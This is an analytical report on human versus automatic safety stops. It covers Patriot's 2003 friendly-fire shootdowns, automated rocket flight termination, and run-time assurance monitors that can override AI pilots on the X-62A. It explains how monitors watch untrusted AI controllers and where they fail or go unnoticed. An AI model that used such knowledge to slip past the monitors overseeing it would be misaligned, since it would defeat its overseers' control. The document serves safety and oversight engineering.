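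If this pattern holds for soldiers, a short course on how a weapon's software works could make operators trust it too much, and they would need much more training to judge well when to trust it. That fits Hawley's complaint about crews who had mastered the drills and thought they were ready. However, the participants were members of the public answering a survey, not soldiers under fire. The experiment is better evidence about who tends to trust a machine than about how many bad shots a trained crew would veto.

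An Army test after the shootdowns, described in Hawley (2007), is closer to the real task. By the summer of 2006 the Army had revised Patriot's software and added a Fire Coordination Center, a larger battalion-level team that would take over the decision to fire from the two people in the van. In the test, mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were in Hawley's words "still all-too-frequent". This is discouraging, since the crews had better software and more people to check it.

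However, the test could not show whether the new centre would work with well-prepared crews, because these crews had completed their training events without reaching the expected level of performance. A later assessment by the Army's evaluators found that the new software required more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for. Citing this finding, Hawley warns that if training does not improve, Patriot may have become too complex for its crews to use effectively.

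### What would have saved the two aircraft

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement in Patriot's decisions, which would require changes to its software, displays and training. It also wanted the Pentagon to fix Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, which had "performed very poorly", and to add safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. More operator involvement improves a person's ability to stop a shot, while IFF and return corridors can block one automatically. These measures would probably have had different effects in the two 2003 cases.

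| Measure | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator approval for every shot | No help if the crew was already in semi-automatic mode | The order to make ready would not have fired a missile, but the crews might have approved the shot anyway |
| Better-trained crews with a wider picture of the airspace | Probably | Possibly, though three groups agreed on the error |
| Working IFF | Yes, according to the British inquiry | Doubtful if the radar was following a false track |
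| Tighter definition of an anti-radiation missile | Probably | No, because the computer reported a ballistic missile |
| Return corridor in which Patriot cannot fire | Probably, if it covered the descent | Only if the block also applied to ballistic missile tracks |

Better training seems most useful against the Tornado error, because a crew that knew how easily an aircraft could match the definition would have had a reason to wait. The most valuable knowledge in the F/A-18 case was much narrower. A tactical director who remembered what "ready" meant in automatic mode would not have given the order, so a clear warning on the display might have done as much as a year of extra training.

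IFF was already supposed to prevent shots at friendly aircraft. The British inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the Tornado from being classified as a missile, but the aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that the cockpit did not display. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the battery had not received the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reported that Central Command's investigation attributed the misidentification to the transponder. That is a fair description of what failed that night, but a check that treats a missing reply as a sign of hostility will eventually encounter a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed.

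A corridor does not depend on the aircraft's equipment. The Tornado's crew followed the published speed and height for returning to base, but those procedures did not account for the Patriot batteries' positions. If Patriot's software had held a matching no-fire sector, it could have blocked the shot even with the transponder dead and the operators convinced that they were under attack. The block would also have worked under either estimate of how much time the Patriot crew had, because it needs no decision at the moment of firing.

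An enemy could exploit either kind of automatic block by imitating a friendly reply, which is easier if the code is unencrypted, or by learning a corridor's route. Commanders can change codes and corridors often, but every change has to reach every battery, and this can fail, as it did with the battery that shot down the Tornado. A unit with an outdated corridor in its computer might be more dangerous to friendly aircraft than one with no corridor, because pilots would rely on the corridor for protection.

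### The missile that gets through

A crew that had vetoed every shot in 2003 would have saved both aircraft and let all nine ballistic missiles through. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine interceptions successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles caused damage or loss of life. By the rule set out earlier, a blanket veto would have been justified only if shooting down a friendly aircraft was more than 4.5 times as bad as letting one missile through, because there were nine missiles and two friendly aircraft. The coalition feared that Iraq's missiles might carry chemical warheads. To use a veto well, a crew therefore has to distinguish good shots from bad ones, and simply becoming more cautious may do more harm than good.

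The trade-off was very different for anti-radiation missiles, because the only target that Patriot engaged as one was the Tornado. In hindsight, blocking all such engagements would have done no harm in that war, although a crew attacked by a real anti-radiation missile would have been unable to engage it.

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, forbade them to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Patriot did not need to engage any more ballistic missiles, which he attributes to luck. He wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place. They protect friendly aircraft well, but during a heavy attack they could amount to a false stop for every battery at once.

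The usefulness of a veto therefore depends on the mix of real missiles and friendly aircraft in the sky. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good crew vetoes 90% of mistaken engagements and wrongly vetoes 5% of sound ones. In a war like that of 2003, with nine real missiles and two mistakes, the crew would save 1.8 aircraft on average and let 0.45 missiles through. With 100 real missiles and the same two mistakes, it would save 1.8 aircraft but let five missiles through. The heavier raid would probably also make the crew less accurate at both kinds of decision, because each check takes time. Hawley himself accepts near-autonomous operation against large numbers of incoming ballistic missiles, and warns that operators who trust the machine too little can overload themselves.

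The Defense Science Board expected future wars to be harder than Iraq, with Patriot fighting missiles and aircraft at the same time. The natural response is to set the level of human control by type of target, with a veto for ballistic missiles and required approval for everything else. This would have helped the Tornado only if the Patriot crew had used the pause to question the symbol. It would not have helped the F/A-18, because the computer had classified the false track as a ballistic missile. An automatic check late in the flight might have caught that error. If the interceptor's seeker had compared its target's speed with that of the expected missile, the interceptor could have broken off when it met a much slower jet. The check would need a generous margin, since a faulty speed reading could make the interceptor abandon a real warhead, which is the kind of false stop the crew's veto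 was supposed to avoid.

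## Rocket launches: from a safety officer's command to automatic destruction

A space rocket that veers off course can threaten a town within minutes, so American launch sites need a way to end its flight. For decades a safety officer on the ground watched each launch and could send a radio command that destroyed the rocket or shut down its engines. Since 2017 some rockets have carried software that does this without a human command. US military policy now requires such software for space launches from its two main sites, Cape Canaveral in Florida and Vandenberg in California. The software follows fixed rules and contains no AI. Because the task stayed the same when software replaced the officer's command, rockets offer a fairly clean comparison of human and automatic stops.

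### Stopping a rocket by hand

The officer had to know where the rocket was and where it would land if its engines stopped at that moment. Defense Daily's *Air Force Eyes Autonomous Flight Safety For All Space Launches* lists the sources of this information: radars, optical trackers and telemetry, the measurements that a rocket radios to the ground. Computers used them to calculate the instantaneous impact point, a dot that moved across the officer's map as the rocket flew. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the dot lies ahead of the rocket by

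distance = forward speed × (climb speed + √(climb speed² + 2 × g × height)) / g

where g is 9.81 m/s². Everything after the first multiplication sign is the time the rocket would take to coast upwards and fall back. A rocket 30 km up, climbing at 800 m/s and moving forwards at 600 m/s, would coast for about 195 seconds and land 117 km ahead.

The map also had impact limit lines, which marked off the places where wreckage must not fall. Destruct lines lay inside them, because the impact point keeps moving while the officer reacts. If the engine in this example starts pushing the rocket sideways at 5 m/s², each second adds 5 m/s of sideways speed, which moves the impact point by almost 1 km over a 195-second fall. If the officer and the radio link need 6 seconds, the destruct line has to lie about 6 km inside the limit line. An automatic stop that took 1 second would need a gap of only about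 1 km.

If the limit lines are 20 km apart, a rocket under an officer's control has a corridor 8 km wide, while one with the automatic stop has 18 km. A slow stop can therefore also cause false stops, because a rocket that strays slightly and would have recovered is more likely to cross the edge of a narrow corridor.

Some rockets have to pass over inhabited land before they reach orbit. The National Academies' *Streamlining Space Launch Range Safety* (2000) describes "gates" in the lines that allow this, including the gates for Africa. An officer ended the flight if the rocket missed its gate.

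To end a flight, the officer operated a switch that sent a coded radio signal to the rocket. An older rule of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, lists the parts of the system that sent the signal. They include linkages, software, auxiliary stations, transmitters, antennas and power supplies, according to the copy on CustomsMobile. A fault in any part without a backup could block the command.

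The officer also needed a rule for when the data stopped. In its *Spaceport of The Future (SOTF) Strategic Guidance* (2023), Space Systems Command, which runs the ranges for the US Space Force, defines "green numbers" as the "duration of acceptable data loss". In the example above, if the impact point was 9 km from the destruct line when the data stopped, a sideways turn of the same strength would bring it to the line in about 9 seconds. After that, the officer could no longer assume that the rocket was safe.

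Safety officers could destroy a failing rocket even under severe pressure. In October 2014 an Antares rocket carrying supplies for the International Space Station failed moments after liftoff from Wallops Flight Facility in Virginia, and the safety officer triggered the termination system before the rocket hit the ground, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Space Force Looks to Range of the Future 2028 Initiative* (2020). Null, Daiker and colleagues (2019), in *Human Systems Integration (HSI) for Safety-Critical Range Operations at Wallops Flight Facility*, write that officers often have to act within seconds. They also report that when Wallops began replacing its displays, NASA had no policy to ensure that such projects applied human-factors principles. Human factors were similarly neglected for Patriot crews.

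TerraDaily's *Streamlining Launch Procedures Wont Compromise Safety* reported that more than 4,600 launches had killed or seriously injured nobody. This record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The National Academies suggested a limit of 30 expected casualties per million launches. At exactly that risk, 4,600 launches would be expected to cause 0.14 casualties in total, so a range that barely met the limit would probably have had a clean record too. The National Academies review also found range managers too cautious, and recommended that they base destruct lines on agreed levels of risk.

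### Moving the decision on board

On 19 February 2017, a SpaceX Falcon 9 became the first rocket to use an automatic system operationally on the Eastern Range at Cape Canaveral. *Air Force Eastern Range innovates, expedites access to space* (Herman, 2017) describes redundant processors on the rocket that combine satellite navigation with inertial sensors, which track movement without an outside signal. Safety analysts write the system's rules, and engineers load them before launch.

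| Step | Officer | Automatic system |
|---|---|---|
| Locate the rocket | Radar, telemetry and optical trackers | Satellite navigation and inertial sensors on board |
| Predict where it would land | Computers on the ground | Processors on board |
| Compare with the limits | Officer watching a map | Pre-loaded rules |
| Send the command | Coded radio signal | Signal inside the rocket |
| End the flight | Explosives or engine shutdown | The same |

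The software repeatedly calculates the impact point, checks it against each boundary and gate, and issues the destruct command if a rule's conditions hold. Designers can guard against a single bad reading by requiring several violations in a row. If the software checked ten times a second and needed three consecutive violations, the delay would be at most about 0.3 seconds. In that time, the impact point in the earlier example would move about 300 metres.

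Designers who use redundant processors must again choose whether either processor can fire the explosives, which leads to more false stops, or both must agree, which leads to more missed stops. They also still need a data-loss rule in case the navigation sensors fail.

### Why the ranges changed

The military's stated reasons were mainly cost and launch rate. In a policy memo of 13 November 2019, quoted by Defense Daily (2020), General John Raymond, then head of Air Force Space Command, wrote that the ranges had to "meet resiliency, cost reduction, and capacity demands". The Air Force also cited ageing infrastructure and a shrinking workforce that was handling as many launches as before or more. After the 2017 flight, Raymond had said that future launches would need fewer radars and less telemetry (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *SpaceX Launch Pioneered Autonomous Termination System*, 2017).

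The savings seem real. By 2022 the new system let Cape Canaveral do without about a dozen facilities per launch, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo*. Defense Daily credits it with enabling three Falcon 9 launches within 11 days. The faster reaction matters for safety, as the corridor example shows, but none of these accounts reports that officers had been failing.

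Raymond's memo gave companies launching into space from the two ranges until 1 October 2025 to switch to automatic systems. Vandenberg Space Force Base's *Flight Termination System*, a web portal for companies that launch there, repeats that deadline. In 2021 United Launch Alliance's Atlas and Delta rockets still had no automatic system, and the company planned to introduce one on their successor, Vulcan.

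The deadline is later for weapons and other vehicles under test. The ranges will support radio destruct commands for existing test programmes until 1 October 2030, and Space Systems Command confirmed in 2023 that the service would end then. The memo does not forbid human stops after that, but a programme that wants one will have to provide its own equipment, and the expense may rule it out.

### Three stops and what went wrong

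Rocket Lab's first Electron rocket took off from New Zealand in May 2017 under an FAA licence. Four minutes into the flight, at an altitude of 224 km, ground equipment temporarily lost contact with it. Safety officials ended the flight, as their standard procedure required. They cut power to the engines, and the rocket broke up as it fell back into the atmosphere, according to NZ Herald. Rocket Lab said in a statement carried by SpaceNews that other data, including its own telemetry, confirmed that the rocket had been on course and working properly.

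Rocket Lab spent two months going through more than 25,000 channels of data and traced the loss of contact to a contractor's misconfigured telemetry equipment. Its chief executive, Peter Beck, blamed "an incorrect tick box", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says* (2017). Clark (2017), in *Rocket Lab finishes test flight inquiry, plans second launch later this year*, describes the fault as a programming error that led a safety officer to send the command too early. Rocket Lab had a reason to blame somebody else, although according to eCommerceNews New Zealand the FAA oversaw the inquiry and was to review the findings.

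The stop was false, but it was not obviously a bad decision. Suppose only 1 loss of contact in 200 means a stray rocket, and failing to stop a stray rocket is 1,000 times as bad as destroying a healthy one. Stopping is then right whenever the chance of a stray exceeds about 0.1%. In this example the chance is 0.5%, so the officials should stop the rocket even though 199 of every 200 such stops would be false. Working data would have removed the dilemma, and the company's own equipment was apparently still receiving some.

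Ground-based software would not have saved the rocket if it had followed the same rule and used the same broken feed. Sensors on the rocket probably would have, because an on-board system can determine its position without a ground station. Rocket Lab announced in 2019 that it had flown an automatic system on Electron.

Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, had the opposite problem on its first flight in April 2023. In a statement reposted by Tesla Oracle, SpaceX wrote that the rocket left its expected path, lost altitude and began to tumble. The automatic system then issued a destruct command and all the detonators fired, but the rocket broke up only after an "unexpected delay", 237.474 seconds after its engines had ignited. SpaceX did not say how long the delay was.

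The software seems to have worked, but the explosives did not break up the rocket when they should have. In the time budget, detection and decision were over, and the delay came in the action step. An officer's command would have set off the same explosives and met the same delay. Aerospace America noted that there was no official public account of how the system should have worked or what had gone wrong. Smithsonian Magazine's *What to Know Ahead of SpaceX's Second Starship Test Flight on Saturday* reports that the FAA later required 63 corrective actions covering the whole accident. SpaceX says that it enhanced and requalified the destruct system.

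On Starship's second flight, in November 2023, the automatic system destroyed the upper stage. Wccftech's *SpaceX Successfully Launches Starship's Second Test & Completes Key Milestone* reported that the system had activated later than expected. But the SpaceX presenter it quotes said only that the system appeared to have triggered "very late in the burn". This phrase means near the end of the engines' planned firing and is not evidence that the system triggered too late.

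The third clear example is Starship's seventh flight, in January 2025, in which the automatic stop appears to have worked. Strong vibrations caused a propellant leak and then a fire, and the upper stage's engines shut down. Zafar reports in *SpaceX Spills The Beans On Starship Flight 7's Surprising Mid-Air Explosion* that, according to SpaceX, the safety systems performed as expected and destroyed the ship before it could leave its permitted path. This is again the company's account of its own system. Three flights are also far too few to compare the error rates of human and automatic stops, and two of the three involved failures in parts that both kinds of stop could share.

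### Who writes the rules and who answers for them

Each range belongs to a Space Launch Delta, a Space Force unit whose safety office develops the mission rules. Under an instruction from Space Systems Command (2022), the unit's commander or a delegate approves the rules for government launches and for commercial launches that use the safety office's services. Only the commander or vice commander may waive a range safety requirement that affects the public.

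The Space Force alone is legally responsible for public safety on launches without an FAA licence. The FAA is responsible for licensed launches, and the ranges accept its decisions on safety standards. Both agencies hold the launch company responsible for operating safely. The company has to follow FAA guidance on writing flight abort rules, which includes a section on the clarity of the rules.

Before a launch from Vandenberg, the company must also show that its system and data are sound. The base's portal points to a certification roadmap, national standards for termination systems, and test cases for the "mission data load", the file of rules for a particular flight. At Cape Canaveral, Space Launch Delta 45's *Launch Safety Software Management* (2023) sets a uniform process for validating the safety office's own software.

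These checks matter more now because an incorrect tick box in the data load could destroy a healthy rocket, as one in the ground equipment did. Space Systems Command wants crews to be able to switch between predefined mission configurations within an hour. Reusing a tested configuration avoids new typing errors, but a mistake in that configuration would affect every flight that used it.

The FAA requires a more reliable flight safety system where a failure could do more harm. It measures that harm by conditional expected casualties, roughly the average number of people a failure would hurt if it happened during a given phase of flight. Above 0.01, the rocket needs a "highly reliable" safety system. Between 0.001 and 0.01, a cheaper "safety-critical" system is enough, though the FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021) calls for more rigour near the top of the range. A company doesn't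 need a termination system if it shows that the possible harm is low enough without one, or that the rocket is reliable enough.

The Pentagon's 2020 principle sets no such numbers. The FAA's approach is better because it concentrates effort where a missed stop would do the most damage and gives engineers numbers to test against.

Automating the last step changed accountability less than one might expect. The Rocket Lab officials were already following a written procedure, so the important judgement belonged to whoever had approved it. In the automatic system, a named commander or a regulator approves the rules for a known rocket on a known path. This approval is much closer to the event than setting a weapon's threshold can be. People can also hold the countdown at any point before liftoff.

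### Would this work for AI weapons?

The strongest part of the comparison is that the termination software works without diagnosing why a rocket is misbehaving. It responds the same way to a jammed nozzle and a guidance bug if they push the impact point towards a city. A similar monitor on an autonomous drone could enforce the time and area limits in the Pentagon's 2023 directive without analysing the AI that steers the drone. This is close to the simple if-then watchdog that Milo Medin described in 2019.

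But such a monitor would not catch a drone that mistakes an ambulance for a radar, because map boundaries can't distinguish the two. Detecting that error requires judging what the target is, and if another AI does this, the same image may fool it too.

Range safety staff also have time that a commander in battle may lack. Space Systems Command aims for a full safety analysis within 72 hours for a returning launch company, and ideally within 24. A drone unit under attack may have minutes to set its limits, and civilians may have moved into the area since the map was drawn.

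Nobody is normally trying to make a launch fail, either. The ranges still protect their destruct commands, and Defense Daily's *Air Force Pursues Western Range Command Destruct Modernization Effort* describes a plan to replace analogue codes with secure digital ones. An on-board system has the advantage of not needing a radio command that an enemy could forge, which matters for the question of destruct commands on missiles, discussed later. But it still needs navigation data, so in a war an enemy who jammed satellite signals could trigger its data-loss rule. Inertial sensors would help, though their errors grow with time.

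Rockets usually have a safe state. Breaking one up over an empty ocean destroys the rocket and its cargo, but that loss is small compared with the harm the rocket could do to a town, so even a weak sign of trouble can justify a stop. An interceptor defending a ship is different because destroying it by mistake may lead to as many deaths as letting it fly on.

Even rockets have no safe state during part of some flights, and the Africa gates are a sensible way to handle this. Safety staff make the last decision while the wreckage would still fall in the sea, because destroying the rocket over land could hurt the people they are trying to protect. The same reasoning would suit an interceptor fired over a city. Its software should make its final check on the target before the point where breaking off would drop debris on houses, even if a later check would be more accurate.

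## Fighter aircraft: software that overrides pilots, and pilots who override software

Many F-16 fighters carry software that takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. AI agents fly the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force uses for experiments, and either software or a human pilot can take control from them. Both aircraft rely on run-time assurance, a method in which simple software monitors a controller that is not fully trusted and replaces it in time to prevent an accident. A false stop does much less harm on an aircraft than on a rocket, because a manoeuvre can usually save the aircraft, while rocket termination software can only end the flight.

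### A monitor with a backup

Run-time assurance divides control of the aircraft among three components. The primary controller flies the mission and can be a human pilot, a neural network or anything else. The backup controller performs one simple manoeuvre, such as rolling upright and pulling up, which engineers can test thoroughly. The monitor passes on the primary controller's commands while the backup could still prevent an accident, and switches to the backup just before it would be too late.

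Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, express this in terms of sets. An aircraft's state, x, is a list of numbers such as its height, speed and dive angle. The allowed set A contains every state that breaks no rule, for example every state in which the aircraft is above the ground. It is not enough to check that the aircraft is in A. An aircraft 10 metres up and diving at 300 metres per second is still in A, and will crash whatever the pilot does. The monitor therefore uses a smaller safe set:

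S = every state from which the backup would keep the aircraft in A from then on

At each step, the monitor predicts the state x′ that the primary controller's next command would lead to. The switching rule is:

if x′ is in S, carry out the command; if not, fly the backup manoeuvre

S is the set of states from which the backup controller can keep the aircraft safe. In theory, an aircraft that starts in S can never leave it. The monitor allows a command only if it leads to another state in S. Otherwise, the backup takes over while the aircraft is still in S. This argument does not depend on how the primary controller works or how bad its commands are, so engineers can replace an AI pilot without verifying the monitor again.

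The software cannot simulate a manoeuvre forever, but it can simulate one until the aircraft reaches a condition that engineers already know to be safe, such as flying in a level circle. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that the backup need not be reliable, provided that the software checks its plans during the flight. If a new plan fails the check, the aircraft can carry out the last one that passed.

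The guarantee applies to a mathematical model, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that it becomes invalid if the real aircraft deviates significantly from the model. A damaged wing, for example, might make the pull-up weaker than the model predicts. Designers can allow for small differences by adding a buffer, so that the backup takes over a little early.

### How low a diving aircraft can go

The F-16's backup manoeuvre is to roll until the wings are level and then pull up at 5 g, five times the normal force of gravity. The height this takes follows from the equations for wings-level flight in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026). If the aircraft dives at angle θ and speed V while pulling n times the force of gravity, it descends at V sin θ and its nose rises at g(n − cos θ)/V, where g is 9.81 m/s². Dividing the first rate by the second and integrating from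 the start of the pull-up to level flight, at constant speed, gives:

height lost while pulling up = (V²/g) × ln((n − cos θ)/(n − 1))

Before the pull-up, the aircraft keeps descending at V sin θ while it rolls upright. Suppose it flies at 335 metres per second (652 knots) and takes 2 seconds to roll. In a 45-degree dive, V²/g is about 11,440 metres and the logarithm is about 0.071, so the aircraft loses about 810 metres of altitude in the pull-up and another 470 in the roll.

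| Dive angle | Height lost while rolling | Height lost while pulling up | Lowest safe starting height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 230 m | 170 m | 400 m |
| 45° | 470 m | 810 m | 1,280 m |
| 60° | 580 m | 1,350 m | 1,930 m |

In the 45-degree dive, S contains only heights above 1,280 metres. Below that height the backup can no longer save the aircraft, so the time budget ends 5.4 seconds before the aircraft would hit the ground. The table also shows why a fixed alarm height would work badly. An alarm at 1,500 metres would come too late in the 60-degree dive and 1,100 metres too early in the 20-degree one. The calculation assumes flat ground and an instant build-up to 5 g, so a real system would need more height.

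### The F-16's ground-collision system

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9 g. According to Hobbs and colleagues, his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet (5,200 metres) to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, ordered him three times to recover, and an automated cockpit warning to pull up sounded. The instructor had noticed the danger and made the right decision, but he couldn't control the student's aircraft, and the student was unconscious.

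The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then took over. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website, gives the height as 8,760 feet and the speed as 652 knots. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet (900 metres) above the ground.

Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and compares it with a stored terrain map plus a buffer. If the path meets the terrain or its buffer, the system flies the recovery and returns control once the aircraft will clear the terrain. This is an automatic disengagement in which software takes control from a person, the reverse of what happened on Air France Flight 447. Returning control to the pilot is also easier, because the aircraft is upright and no longer heading for the ground. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that the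 system contains no machine learning.

The collision-avoidance system's designers ranked preventing collisions third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. Hobbs and colleagues write that this order was critical to the system's acceptance.

- **Do no harm.** The pilot can interrupt a recovery or start one by hand. The system must not act during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when its nose is too high relative to the airflow, because a sudden manoeuvre could then be dangerous. It must also stay out of the way if a component it depends on has failed. A broken navigation unit might otherwise lead it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground.
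- **Do not interfere.** The system must not act during a landing, which would otherwise look like a collision. The pilot can turn it off or select how much protection it gives.
- **Prevent collisions.** The system must start a recovery when the predicted path meets the terrain.

A launch range ends a rocket's flight when it lacks reliable data, but Auto GCAS does nothing in that situation, on the assumption that the pilot is in control. Both choices make sense, because a stray rocket has nobody aboard to correct it, while an F-16 with a faulty sensor nearly always has a conscious pilot.

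### Keeping false recoveries rare

Pilots would not tolerate many false stops, which engineers here call nuisance activations. In a study of pilots' attitudes during the system's development, one pilot said a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. A false stop can therefore lead to missed stops later.

Suppose one version of the system prevents 98% of ground collisions when it is on, but its false recoveries lead 10% of pilots to turn it off. A second version prevents only 90%, but no pilot turns it off. If the pilots who turn off the first version are as likely to crash as the others, it prevents about 88% of collisions overall, while the second prevents 90%. The second version is less effective when switched on but saves more lives, which is a good reason to rank "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions".

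The designers needed to define when a recovery starts too early. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles, pulled up when the approach became uncomfortable, and then rated the timing and how anxious they had felt. The designers concluded that a recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, since an alert pilot would already have pulled up. In the 45-degree dive above, the aircraft descends about 355 metres in 1.5 seconds, so the system can start its recovery between 1,640 and 1,280 metres without annoying an alert pilot or hitting the ground.

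This is an unusually good way to set a threshold, because the data came from pilots like those whose lives would depend on it, and they could feel what an early or late recovery was like. Nobody can run a comparable experiment to set the confidence level at which an air-defence battery should break off an engagement.

The threshold still does not suit every mission, so pilots can choose between a normal mode and a "min" mode, which shrinks the buffers for low flying and gives less protection. Engineers are still working on the problem. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) proposes a different control method to reduce early activations and false alarms.

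Letting pilots interrupt a recovery also carries the risk that a disoriented pilot, though not an unconscious one, might cancel a correct recovery because it feels wrong. But if pilots could not interrupt, they would have no way to stop a false recovery, for instance in close formation, and would probably trust the system less. The designers' choice to allow interruption seems right for a crewed fighter, where a person with a good view of the situation is usually available.

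### Twelve pilots and eleven aircraft

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The source, AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is undated, so the true count may be higher. The extra pilot was presumably in a two-seat F-16. The 2025 paper on nuisance-free design cites a projection of nine pilots and 11 aircraft saved over the F-16's remaining service life. The system has already met or passed that forecast, unless AFRL's count includes some F-35s, which received the technology in 2019.

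The number of saves leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent, so it does not give a success rate. AFRL says that 75% of F-16 fatalities occur when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98% of these. The 98% figure is the developer's estimate of what the system can do, and pilots can turn the system off.

Air Combat Command, which oversees the Air Force's fighters, reports 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights, with no failures. If the true failure rate per recovery were 0.18%, a record that clean would still occur about one time in 20, so a much higher rate is unlikely. The tests don't show how often the system fails to start a recovery when it should.

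The Air Force had installed the software on more than 600 F-16s by 2016. *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (Teichmann, 2026) reports that the Air Force is still expanding and upgrading it. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* traces the system to nearly three decades of research by the company, AFRL and NASA. Much of the difficulty was deciding when the software should not intervene.

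### An AI pilot with two stops behind it

The X-62A, also called VISTA, can imitate the handling of other aircraft, which makes it a convenient test bed for new control software. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, first flew AI agents on it in December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place, aviation had historically prohibited machine learning because of the high risk and the lack of independent control. The X-62A provides that control in two ways.

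*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses a hypothetical test in which a neural network flies an X-62A in formation. According to the paper, the X-62A's simulation system confines experiments to a smaller range of flight conditions than an F-16 can handle. If the aircraft crosses one of the limits, an automatic safety trip switches off the experimental software and the aircraft goes back to flying like an ordinary F-16. The gap between the two ranges gives the safety pilot room to recover.

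The safety pilots also have a switch that disengages the AI whether or not a trip has fired. The X-62A therefore has both the human and the automated disengagement that the Defense Innovation Board mentioned in 2019. Its safe state is one of the best available to any military AI system, because disengaging the AI leaves trained pilots at the controls of an aircraft they know how to fly. But this works only if the pilots are paying attention and the AI leaves the aircraft in a condition from which they can recover.

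In September 2023, an AI-flown X-62A met a crewed F-16 in simulated dogfights. The testers began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose passes. In a video quoted in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, Lieutenant Colonel Maryann Karlen of the Test Pilot School said that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds apart. That is too little time for a safety pilot to detect an error, decide to act and turn the aircraft away, so the pilot had to see a bad pass developing several seconds earlier.

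The Air Force announced in April 2024 that the safety pilots had not needed to use the switch during the dogfights. Press accounts repeated this, including DefenseScoop (2024) and The Aviationist's *AI Flew X-62 VISTA During Simulated Dogfight Against Manned F-16* (2024). The claim covers only the human stop, not how often, if ever, an automatic trip switched the AI off or whether the AI flew close to its limits. If an automatic trip fired early enough, the pilots would have had no reason to use the switch.

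The sample was also small. The Aviationist reports 21 test flights, only some of which were dogfights. Even if the pilots had not needed the switch on any of them, the AI might still need stopping on as many as 13% of flights, since at that rate 21 flights in a row would need no stop about one time in 20. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, said that the team had complied with "American norms for safe and ethical use of autonomous technology". His claim is easy to accept with respect to the Pentagon's 2020 principle, which the X-62A's two stops satisfy.

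Over those 21 flights, the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, or nearly 5,000 per flight. Without independent stops, each new version would have needed much more checking before anyone flew it. The lighter checking is only possible if the stops stay unchanged, because a change to the software that runs them would need as much testing as the original.

### Gentler limits

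Switching off the AI at a limit ends the test, and in combat it might end the mission. In September 2024, engineers flew a less abrupt system on the X-62A, described by Singletary and colleagues. It blends two commands:

command sent to the aircraft = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The backup's share of control, λ, is e^(−βh), where h measures how far the aircraft is inside the safe set and β sets how early the backup begins to act. If β is 1, the backup's share is 5% when h is 3, 37% when h is 1 and 100% when h reaches 0. In these tests the backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn.

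A human pilot, not an AI, flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break the limits. In one test the pilot tried to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend below a floor of 18,700 feet, and the system kept the aircraft between them. The system succeeded in all 14 test scenarios, over five flights. In the g-force test, the aircraft exceeded its 4 g limit by a fraction of a g because it responded to commands with a slight delay. This overshoot was impossible in the simplified model used for the proof, so even in a successful test the aircraft's behavior differed slightly from what had been proved.

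An AI agent should be no harder for the system to contain than a human pilot, since the proof does not depend on who gives the commands. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports that a related system kept a neural-network pilot within its limits, but only in simulation.

However, blending may make supervision harder. Auto GCAS alerts the pilot when a recovery starts and ends, but a system designed to avoid abrupt changes could correct an AI pilot for minutes without the safety pilot noticing anything wrong. Displaying λ in the cockpit would help, because a value that keeps rising means the AI keeps heading for a limit.

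### Real sensors and uncrewed aircraft

Until recently, the AI agents on the X-62A had an easier job than a combat pilot. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, lists what was still missing: real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries and missions other than air combat. Engineers added a real-world sensor in April 2026. In a programme called Have Heat, an AI agent used the sensor's infrared data to intercept a T-38 jet 27 times over eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026).

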